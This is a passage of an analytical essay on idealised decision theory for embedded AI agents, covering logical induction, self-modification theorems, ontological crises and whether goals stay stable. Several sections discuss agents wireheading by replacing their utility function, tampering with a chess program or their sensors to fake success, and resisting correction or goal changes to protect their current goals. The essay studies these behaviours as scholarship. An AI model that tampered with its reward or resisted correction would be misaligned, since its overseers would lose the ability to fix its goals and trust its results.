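Even without realizability, a Bayesian agent is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, though that hypothesis may itself predict badly. Suppose we measure prediction error in bits, so that giving half as much probability to what actually happens adds one bit. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the agent's total error can exceed that hypothesis's error by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the agent runs. The bound holds because the agent always gives a sequence of observations at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

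Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time or 25 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, one side typically leads by about eight, and a lead of eight makes the agent 6,561 times as confident in one hypothesis as in the other. If the tosses continue for ever, the lead will switch between heads and tails infinitely often, and the agent will keep becoming almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

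This agent is coherent. When it favours the first hypothesis, it will pay up to about 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth 50 cents. It is not guaranteed to lose on any particular toss, so this is not a Dutch book, but it will lose money on average.

Demski and Garrabrant list several other failures. The agent's estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and it may be wrong about what causes what. It is also unknown whether AIXI would act well in a world outside its prior, because the existing proofs that it chooses good actions assume realizability. Infra-Bayesianism weakens this assumption but still requires at least one partial hypothesis to be true.

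Emmy may be able to state the truth about her universe even if she cannot picture it in detail. The laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions might fit on a page. She would then have the right hypothesis but be unable to work out most of its consequences.

### Facts that thinking can settle

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure about a computer's output. The output may depend on a coin toss you did not see, so you need to find out how the coin landed. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, so you could find the answer by thinking for long enough. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty.

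Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact such as the value of that digit. Suppose the digit is 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, it follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement cannot be less probable than one it follows from, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that one's beliefs imply.

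Dutch book arguments rely on the same assumption. Suppose an agent that has not calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of 10 per cent. It will then buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. Someone who has done the calculation can buy the ticket from the agent if the digit is a 7 and sell it to the agent if not. The agent is certain to lose, because there is no possible world in which the digit is different. By this standard, any agent that has not worked out all of mathematics is incoherent, even if it never discovers anything new about the physical world.

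More computing power would not fully solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can assign probabilities that are consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent could start with inconsistent probabilities and update them on each new proof, but then none of its hypotheses would be correct, and its beliefs could swing back and forth like those of the agent with the coin.

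### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the Dutch book standard with a weaker one that a program can meet. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the agent gives the statement a probability of 30 per cent and will buy or sell shares at that price. The agent updates its prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

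A trader is a program that buys and sells shares based on the prices so far. We calculate what its cash and shares would be worth under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the list does not yet rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed level. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market, where "efficient" means that the time the trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An agent that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can be one.

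Suppose a fast program can generate an endless series of theorems that each take a long time to prove, and the agent keeps pricing them at 90 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy another. It makes ten cents each time, so its total profit grows without limit while it never risks more than 90 cents. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so they must rise towards a dollar for new theorems in the series, even if the proofs take longer and longer to arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

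Similar arguments show that the price of each statement settles down and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. They also show that if no efficient method can predict the later digits of π, the agent learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent. Its present beliefs also come to match what it expects to believe later, on average. This extends the averaging rule behind Good's theorem to an agent that changes its mind by thinking.

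A logical inductor can have sensible beliefs about itself. For example, its market can trade on the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would have no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader to change its orders gradually as prices change, so that there is always a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. When there is one such statement for each day, the prices approach 50 cents over the series.

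This partly answers Villarreal's objection, in *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, that any such ranking depends on an earlier process that gave the symbols their meaning. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm receives only numbered statements, such as "92305 or 19666 is true", and it still develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic. A trader can profit when the prices of a statement and its negation add up to less than a dollar, without knowing what either means. An agent can therefore make its beliefs more consistent before settling what its symbols refer to, though it would need to settle this before acting on those beliefs.

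The criterion also allows much bad reasoning. A trader that takes a million dollars from the agent and then stops does not count as exploiting it, because the trader's gains are limited. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long that will be. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no way to prioritise questions.

It also explains little about scientific discovery. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's theory did not fully explain Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's general theory of relativity gained support because it explained the orbit fully. Garrabrant and colleagues want to explain how a reasoner comes up with such a theory. But their algorithm finds patterns by working through every efficient method of detecting them, which they describe as "sheer brute force".

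### Value without complete worlds

Villarreal is right that embedded agents, at least, can rank only representations of the world, not its actual states. A state in Savage's sense includes everything relevant, and an embedded agent like Emmy could not write down even one complete state of her world.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, starts from a similar observation but concludes that the agent can still be coherent. He rejects what he calls the reductive view of utility, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and a utility function is a program that calculates a number from that configuration. Under this view, an agent that cares about beauty would need a program that could find beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

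Demski prefers a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It assigns probabilities and values to propositions, which are things the agent can consider, such as "it will rain" or "I search for alien life". The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". The theory does not need complete worlds, and its axioms assume that every proposition can be divided into more detailed ones.

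The main requirement is that values must be consistent when the agent divides a proposition. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" must be

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose Villarreal's scientist is considering the proposition that her telescopes will pick up a repeating signal. She divides it into three possibilities.

| Source of the signal | Probability | Value |
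|---|---|---|
| A star | 0.08 | 5 |
| Friendly aliens | 0.015 | 200 |
| Hostile aliens | 0.005 | −200 |

The value of "a signal from aliens" is (0.015 × 200 − 0.005 × 200)/0.02 = 100. The value of "a signal" is therefore (0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 100)/0.1 = 24. If she had not thought about whether the aliens would be friendly, she could have valued a signal from aliens at 100 directly and reached the same result.

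Suppose she then reads an argument and concludes that hostile aliens are as likely as friendly ones, each with a probability of 0.01. The value of a signal from aliens falls to 0, and the value of a signal overall falls to 4. The values of the possibilities in the table have not changed, but she could divide those possibilities further, and new beliefs about the details could change their values too.

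"I search" is also a proposition, so it has a single value, which the scientist can calculate without describing a complete world. The theory requires her to have a value for a signal from aliens and to use it consistently, but it doesn't imply that this value should be 100. The same is true of Karni and Vierø's value for an unknown result.

Demski also argues that this approach allows preferences that the reductive view rules out. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate the utility of every complete world, because it would keep checking forever in a world where the agent never presses the button. But the agent may still be able to calculate an expected value. Say it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The expected value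 starts at 0, then falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press and to −6 after two. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent should press it.

A critical review published with Demski's essay objects that such calculations are not always possible. In the reviewer's example, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this process day by day, but it cannot calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that would require knowing how likely a random program is to halt.

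Demski proposes replacing exact expected values with estimates that only have to resist exploitation, as in logical induction. He admits that such an agent might put off a useful task forever while still believing it will do the task eventually. The belief would be false but coherent, because no finite amount of evidence could refute it.

The reviewer's other objection is closer to Villarreal's concern. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions, or how the values of those propositions should change after an observation. Demski's scientist can rank representations as long as she knows what they represent. If a discovery changes what "alien" or "signal" means, the averaging rule does not determine which of her old values should carry over.

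### Five dollars or ten

The averaging formula has another weakness when an agent applies it to its own actions. The formula divides by a proposition's probability to find its value. If Emmy is certain that she will not do something, the probability that she does it is zero and the value is undefined, so she may be unable to compare what she will do with what she could have done.

Demski and Garrabrant show that the problem is deeper than division by zero. In their example, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it proves that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5. If it finds no such proof, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5:

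1. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".
2. If there were a proof of S, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
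5. So there is a proof of S, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent went wrong without making a logical mistake. In logic, every claim about what happens if the agent takes an action is true when it does not take that action, but choosing well requires some of those claims to be false.

One possible remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, so that it never becomes certain of its own action and sometimes sees the results of the alternative. But a random action may have different results from a deliberate one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her program. The interviewer might overlook a theft that could happen only as a rare random act, but would not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy. If the applicant learned about stealing only from her random thefts, she would underestimate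 how much a policy of stealing would reduce her chance of being hired.

People take the $10 without trouble, so there is presumably a good way to reason about such choices. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands well enough to write down.

### Agents that predict themselves

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google made progress on part of this problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as free choices, while agents in the new framework also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including the agent and any other agents it meets.

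This makes realizability harder to achieve. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might be following. If the first agent's actual policy is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But the second agent may then choose a different policy, which may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding this policy can change the first agent's policy again, and the process can continue without end.

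The solution is a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents who reason with it. One can be built with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Meulemans and colleagues developed an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor. With either, the true universe is among the hypotheses, and the agents' predictions of each other and of themselves converge to the true probabilities. Over time, each agent's policy becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs.

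Self-prediction can change how an agent ranks its options. Suppose two copies of the same agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will not cooperate, because it gets more by refusing whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the copy will match its choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and refusing is worth q + 5(1 − q), so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7. Both agents maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities for the copy's choice.

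The framework puts the agent inside its world but doesn't make it smaller than its world. The agent starts with a prior over all computable universes and updates it exactly. Meulemans and colleagues note that further reasoning would be redundant for such an agent, so it has none of the logical uncertainty that Garrabrant and colleagues studied. It also takes turns with its environment, acting and then receiving a percept, whereas Emmy has no such clear boundary between herself and the world.

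Self-prediction can also make dogmatic beliefs harder to escape, because an agent may treat any departure from its usual policy as strong evidence that it is in a low-reward universe.

### Coherence for agents with limits

An agent that is part of its world cannot be ideally coherent, because no physical agent can rank every policy by its exact expected utility and no computable agent can have fully consistent beliefs about arithmetic. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture. He describes an alternative in which the agent considers only beliefs simple enough to compute with, and after each observation adopts whichever of these is closest to the exact update.

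Villarreal is right that no real agent can work out everything its beliefs imply. This limit on calculation affects an agent that only does arithmetic as well as one that searches for alien life. It does not imply that an agent's preferences must stay contradictory, because an agent that notices a contradiction can correct it. A logical inductor eventually corrects any contradiction that an efficient trader could exploit without limit.

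This weaker form of coherence depends on how much computing power the traders have. A market that traders with little computing power cannot exploit may be easy for a more powerful trader to exploit. Yudkowsky made a similar point informally when he wrote that a superintelligence's remaining inconsistencies would be too subtle for humans to spot. Logical induction shows that this relative coherence is possible, at least for beliefs. Extending it to choices would require a better account of how an agent should evaluate actions it will not take.

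Relative coherence also takes time to develop. An agent that has assigned probabilities to millions of similar statements will have learned most of the patterns in them, but it may assign very inaccurate probabilities to the first statements in a new field. An open-ended agent keeps entering new fields, so some of its beliefs will always be at this early stage. A forecaster could reasonably treat it as an expected-utility maximiser on questions it has studied for a long time, but would have much less reason to do so where it has just made a discovery.

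## Whether goals survive a change in the agent's picture of the world

Omohundro's argument that a superintelligence would protect its goals was about an agent that could rewrite itself or that someone might tamper with. An agent may also discover that the things it wants do not exist in the form it imagined, and it then has to work out what its old goal requires.

### The case for protecting a goal

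Bostrom calls Omohundro's idea "goal-content integrity". In Bostrom's version, which Petersen quotes in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent would oppose a change that made it want as few as possible, because it judges the change by its current goal.

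Bostrom thinks this reasoning applies to almost any final goal, meaning anything an agent wants for its own sake. Gallow tests the idea in *Instrumental Divergence* on an agent with randomly chosen desires. The agent can keep its desires and then choose between two results, *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about the result, keeping its desires is better when it prefers *b* and no worse when it prefers *a*.

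The agent may also care whether its desires change. It then compares "change and get a" with the better of "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the values of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

This is a bias towards keeping goals, and some situations reverse it. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one again. The agent should press the left button and let its goal change, because the goal will soon change back. To protect its goal, it would have to press neither button, and so would never get any of the left presses it wants.

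### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action does something in the world and also selects the agent's utility function for the next step. In a second version, the action selects the agent's next policy instead. A utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, based on the history up to that point. Later steps count for less, because the value of a step k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1.

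One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that is always 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent values each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if self-modification had no effect on them.
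- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and takes into account how a modification would change its later actions.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 10. The agent earns an average of 0.5 per step while it is trying to win. It stops trying from the step after the replacement, and then earns an average of 0.1 per step.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
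|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, one optimal policy is to always choose the utility function that is constantly 1, because nothing can score higher. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. It may still modify itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster.

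The proof for the realistic agent is short. If the agent adopted a policy that would act worse after some percept, as judged by its present utility function, its expected utility would fall now, because it gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore will not adopt such a policy. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which would also be true of an ignorant agent.

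The result for the realistic agent assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that its beliefs and utility function depend on what it does in the world and what it observes, not on whether it has modified itself. The model also leaves out changes that other people make to the agent. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own actions lead to, and it does not stop the chess agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win.

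Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, since they maximise that function. They also warn that such an agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal.

A further assumption, which matters most for an agent that makes discoveries, is that its present utility function already covers every future history. This is true by construction in the model, because the percepts come from a fixed, finite set and the utility function gives a number to every sequence of actions and percepts. However much the agent learns about the causes of its percepts, it can never meet a history that its utility function does not cover.

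To turn "make paperclips" into a goal defined over histories, the agent or its designer must work out which histories contain paperclips. The answer depends on a model of the world that the agent may later replace.

### A corridor with an extra place

An agent's ontology is the set of states or kinds of thing it uses to model the world. If its utility function refers to that ontology and it adopts a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it cannot make plans until it has translated the goal into the new ontology. Peter de Blanc, who proved the theorem about unbounded utility, named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

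In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc constructs a map, φ, from the new model to the old one. The map may be uncertain, so it gives each new place a probability of corresponding to each old place. The utility of a new place is the average utility of the old places it might correspond to.

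He wanted the map to depend only on how the models work, not on how anyone labels their states. If the two models had the same structure, the map should match them exactly, and if they were nearly the same, nearly exactly. To achieve this, he also used a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, which need not be an exact inverse of the first.

A program chooses the two maps together by testing how well each model can stand in for the other. It takes a place in the new corridor, translates it into the old model, predicts what a step to the left would do there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, if T₀ and T₁ give the effects of an action in the old and new models, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁. The program repeats the comparison for steps to the right and for translation in the opposite direction. It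 also compares what the agent would see in each place.

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability that a model gives directly and q is the probability that results from the translation. The sum is zero if they agree, and infinite if the translation rules out something that the model allows. The program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch. This process can get stuck, and it stopped at several different solutions. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

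| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions one barely plausible alternative, that the agent should stand one step from the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought.

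The map also preserves most of the agent's information. Translating each old place into the new model and back returns the same place with a probability of at least 85 per cent. The new middle place has no counterpart in the old model, so translating it into the old model and back returns the middle only about 28 per cent of the time.

The goal of being at the right end carries over easily because the agent can see when it is there. Each model has exactly one place with that view, so matching the new right end to any other old place would predict the wrong view. The result is less clear for a goal that the sensors do not distinguish from other states.

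Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand at old place 3. By the same map, new place 3 has a utility of about 0.5 and new place 4 has a utility of 1, so the agent should go to new place 4. Both old place 3 and new place 4 are second from the right, but old place 3 was also third from the left. If the designer chose it because of a door two steps from the left end, the agent will now stand in the wrong place. In a corridor of four places, "second from the right" and "third from the left" are the same goal, so the original utility function contains no information about which one the designer meant.

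### From classical to quantum physics

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same. It also depends on the two models being similar. De Blanc expects them to be similar because they describe the same reality, but two theories can agree about what an agent will observe and disagree about almost everything else.

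His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not fundamental or sharply defined objects, and the agent's new ontology may not include them at all.

This goal might survive, because the two theories give nearly the same predictions for thermometer readings in an ordinary room. A map that preserved those predictions would probably preserve the goal. But the agent might instead want a particle to have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time. No quantum state meets that description, so the agent would have to settle for the nearest substitute, and would need a way to decide which substitute is nearest.

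De Blanc suggests that a designer could prepare for such changes by writing a utility function for one ontology, listing other ontologies the agent might come to believe in, and translating the function into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility for every case on the list, much as Everitt and colleagues assume. But the problem of unawareness remains, because a designer who had never thought of quantum physics could not have put it on the list.

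An agent can avoid the crisis by having goals that concern only its percepts, as AIXI does. A new theory changes the agent's explanation of its percepts but not the set of percepts it could receive. But such an agent, like AIXI, may tamper with its input instead of changing the world. In the corridor, an agent that wants to see the right end would be just as satisfied with a picture of the right end in front of its camera. De Blanc rejects percept-based goals for this reason.

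Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can prevent such self-delusion by defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of its environment. The goal then depends on the model again, which reintroduces the risk of an ontological crisis. For Hibbard, keeping an AI system true to its design intentions as it evolves is a separate problem.

Even percept-based goals are safe only while the sensors stay the same. If an agent builds a new kind of telescope, it will receive percepts that its old utility function may not cover.

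### Whether a translation can be neutral

An optimist can argue that translating goals into a new picture of the world will usually leave them intact. People still wanted tables after learning that solid objects are mostly empty space. A better theory normally has to explain why the old one worked, and that explanation connects the old concepts to the new ones. In an online discussion, someone who had written an earlier essay on ontological crises in humans suggested that there might be a generic algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other, and thought it too early to rule this out.

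That discussion concerned *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Taylor doubts that such an algorithm exists. Ideally, the new ontology would contain everything in the old one and add detail. Historical changes in physics were not like this, so any map between the old and new theories has to distort something. Taylor compares this mapping to matching a house plan to the actual building after finding that it has more rooms than the plan shows and that they connect differently.

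One could choose the map with the least distortion, which de Blanc measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taylor replied to the commenter that the choice of measure seems more like a preference than something rationality could settle. The corridor example supports this, because a measure that gave more weight to distances from the left end could have favoured new place 3 over new place 4, and the old model gives no reason to prefer either measure.

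Taylor places this argument between two extreme views and rejects both. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. According to the opposite view, which Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. On Taylor's "oblique" view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones, and an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and values that don't.

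Taylor argues, in part, that behaviour does not determine this division. Suppose one agent thinks a resource is equally likely to be at site A or site B, and assigns a value of 12 to finding it at A and 10 to finding it at B. Searching A is then worth 6 to this agent, and searching B is worth 5. A second agent thinks A is twice as likely as B, but assigns a value of only 6 to finding the resource at A and still 10 to finding it at B. For this agent, searching A is worth 4 and searching B about 3.3. Each option is worth two thirds as much to the second agent as to the first, so the two always make the same choice.

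Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others, because someone could reply that agents have a fixed component of belief as well as a fixed component of value. The example is also compatible with stable behaviour, since two descriptions may fit an agent equally well even if its beliefs and values never change.

Another argument uses logical induction, the market in mathematical statements. A designer could add symbols for utility to the market's language, so that it sets prices for statements about how good an outcome is. With more reasoning, these prices would change and become more consistent with each other. But different markets could converge to different prices, because a statement that nobody can prove or refute may end up with almost any price consistent with the rest.

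A defender of fixed goals can answer that the agent is only finding out what its goal implies. If a formula determines how good an outcome is, a better estimate of the result doesn't change the goal, just as calculating a digit of π doesn't change the digit. This is a good answer when the original goal settles the matter. Otherwise, nothing in that goal makes the agent's later judgement right or wrong, and Taylor's description seems more accurate.

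Several commenters thought Taylor's conclusions went too far. One argued that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality. This is compatible with the argument about translation, because an agent whose goal already fits the true ontology does not need to translate it. But a designer would have to know the true ontology to build such an agent.

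Taylor guesses about 3 degrees on a scale where 0 means intelligence wholly determines values and 90 means the two are orthogonal. The same commenter guessed 60. Taylor says it is unclear what the number would measure. Taylor also accepts that an agent whose judgements changed too often would be open to money pumps, so there is some pressure towards stable values even on the oblique view.

### Learning what the goal was

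Petersen argues that most goals are incomplete even before any scientific revolution. For example, it is unclear whether staples, objects 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation count as paperclips, and whether a paperclip still counts if no paper is left for it to hold. A designer could answer some of these questions in advance but not all, so a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn the rest.

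It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it revises the goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no such standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, because it motivates David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot change what a person ultimately wants.

Petersen answers that the agent can revise its goal to make its beliefs and goals more coherent as a whole. His notion of coherence is broader than the axioms of expected utility because it includes how well the agent's beliefs and aims support each other. For example, if the agent's goal both requires and forbids very small paperclips, the agent has to resolve the conflict. If the agent learns that a material does not exist, it should stop trying to make paperclips from that material. Petersen thinks this standard is definite enough to guide the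 agent but too formal to count as a goal.

He finds something similar in a design Bostrom discusses, where an agent considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability of being the right one. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its designers wanted usable paperclips or any paperclips. One plan makes 100 usable clips, so it is worth 100 either way. Another makes 150 clips that nobody can use. If the agent thinks the probability that its designers wanted usable clips is 0.2, the second plan is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120, and the agent prefers it. If new evidence raises that probability to 0.5, the second plan is worth only 75, and the agent switches to the first.

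The agent has followed the same rule throughout. Its belief about which utility function was right has changed, and an observer might mistake this for a change of goal. If the designers can specify what "right" means, this agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a fixed goal. Petersen notes that nobody knows how to specify this in detail, and the agent's standard for what is right may also be subject to an ontological crisis.

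Petersen also argues that this kind of learning could make a superintelligence ethical. An agent that cares about the goals of its future selves has no clear reason to exclude copies and descendants. He extends the same concern backwards to the people who designed the agent, and from them to everyone else. An agent that makes its goals cohere with all of theirs would be reasoning ethically, or close to it.

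The step from future selves back to the designers' intentions is doubtful. A future self matters to the agent because it will help or hinder the agent's present goals, whereas the designers' intentions matter only if the agent already cares about them. Petersen also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a tyrant could coherently aim to maximise suffering. Petersen exempts from his argument goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as making copies of one exactly described paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. His point that goals are incomplete is more secure, because it does not depend on how an agent completes them.

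### Whether an agent may simply drop a goal

A different objection is that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, even if it understands them perfectly. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, because their argument is supposed to hold whatever the agent wants. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

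In one of their examples, which a critic retells in simplified form, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day but does not press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

The critic objects that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues reply that she can rationally set herself up to fail at a goal if she will have given it up by the time she fails. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she later fails at it.

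According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, the "wide-scope" view of means-rationality allows someone who has an end but does not intend the means she thinks necessary to become consistent in three ways. She can intend the means, give up the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. A standard objection is that these are not equally rational. The wide-scope view makes Southan and colleagues' position easier to accept, because it treats giving up the end as a legitimate way to become consistent.

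The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues does not have this freedom. Suppose a blue wall is worth 10 to it and pressing the button costs 1. The agent values the second day by the utility function it has on the first, so pressing is worth 9 and not pressing, which leaves the wall unpainted, is worth 0. Losing the goal would not change these values, because the unpainted wall would still be part of the history the agent evaluates on the first day.

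In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that an agent judging each day by the goal it had that day would want to switch at once to very easy goals, as the hedonistic agent would. Southan replied that the paper is not about hedonistic agents and does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. It claims only that doing so would not be irrational. He also agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

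The disagreement is largely about what it means to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and an intention can lapse completely. The commenters meant something more like Gandhi's opposition to murder, which would also make him unwilling to become someone who did not mind murder. Southan granted that future AI systems may well have such preferences, but he thinks this would be because of how people had built them and would not follow from instrumental rationality alone.

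The prediction that an AI's goals will be stable therefore depends on the coherence argument. The timing problem does not arise for a superintelligence that maximises the expected value of a utility function over whole histories. But if the coherence argument fails, a forecaster needs another reason to think an AI system will care about what happens after its goals have changed. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his theorems, but he calls the assumption substantive and is sceptical of the usual arguments for it.

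### Contradictory, changing and incomplete goals

Critics of the fixed-goal picture have made three claims that are easy to confuse, though any of them can be true without the others. Villarreal claims that a superintelligence's preferences will be incoherent at a single time. Deutsch expects its goals to change over time. Petersen suggests, through questions about paperclips, that its goals were never fully determinate.

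Yudkowsky's pizza diner could keep his circular preferences for his whole life. They would always be incoherent and would never change.

Petersen describes a woman with the opposite problem, whom the philosopher Sharon Street calls Hortense. Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. When Tuesday comes she is horrified and cancels. A utility function could describe her preferences on any given day, but it would have to be a different one on Tuesdays. If booking and cancelling each carry a fee, she pays both and gets nothing, so she has followed a dominated strategy even though her preferences were coherent each day.

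An agent that wants to avoid such losses has a reason to prevent goal changes it can foresee, but it cannot plan around a change caused by a discovery it has not imagined.

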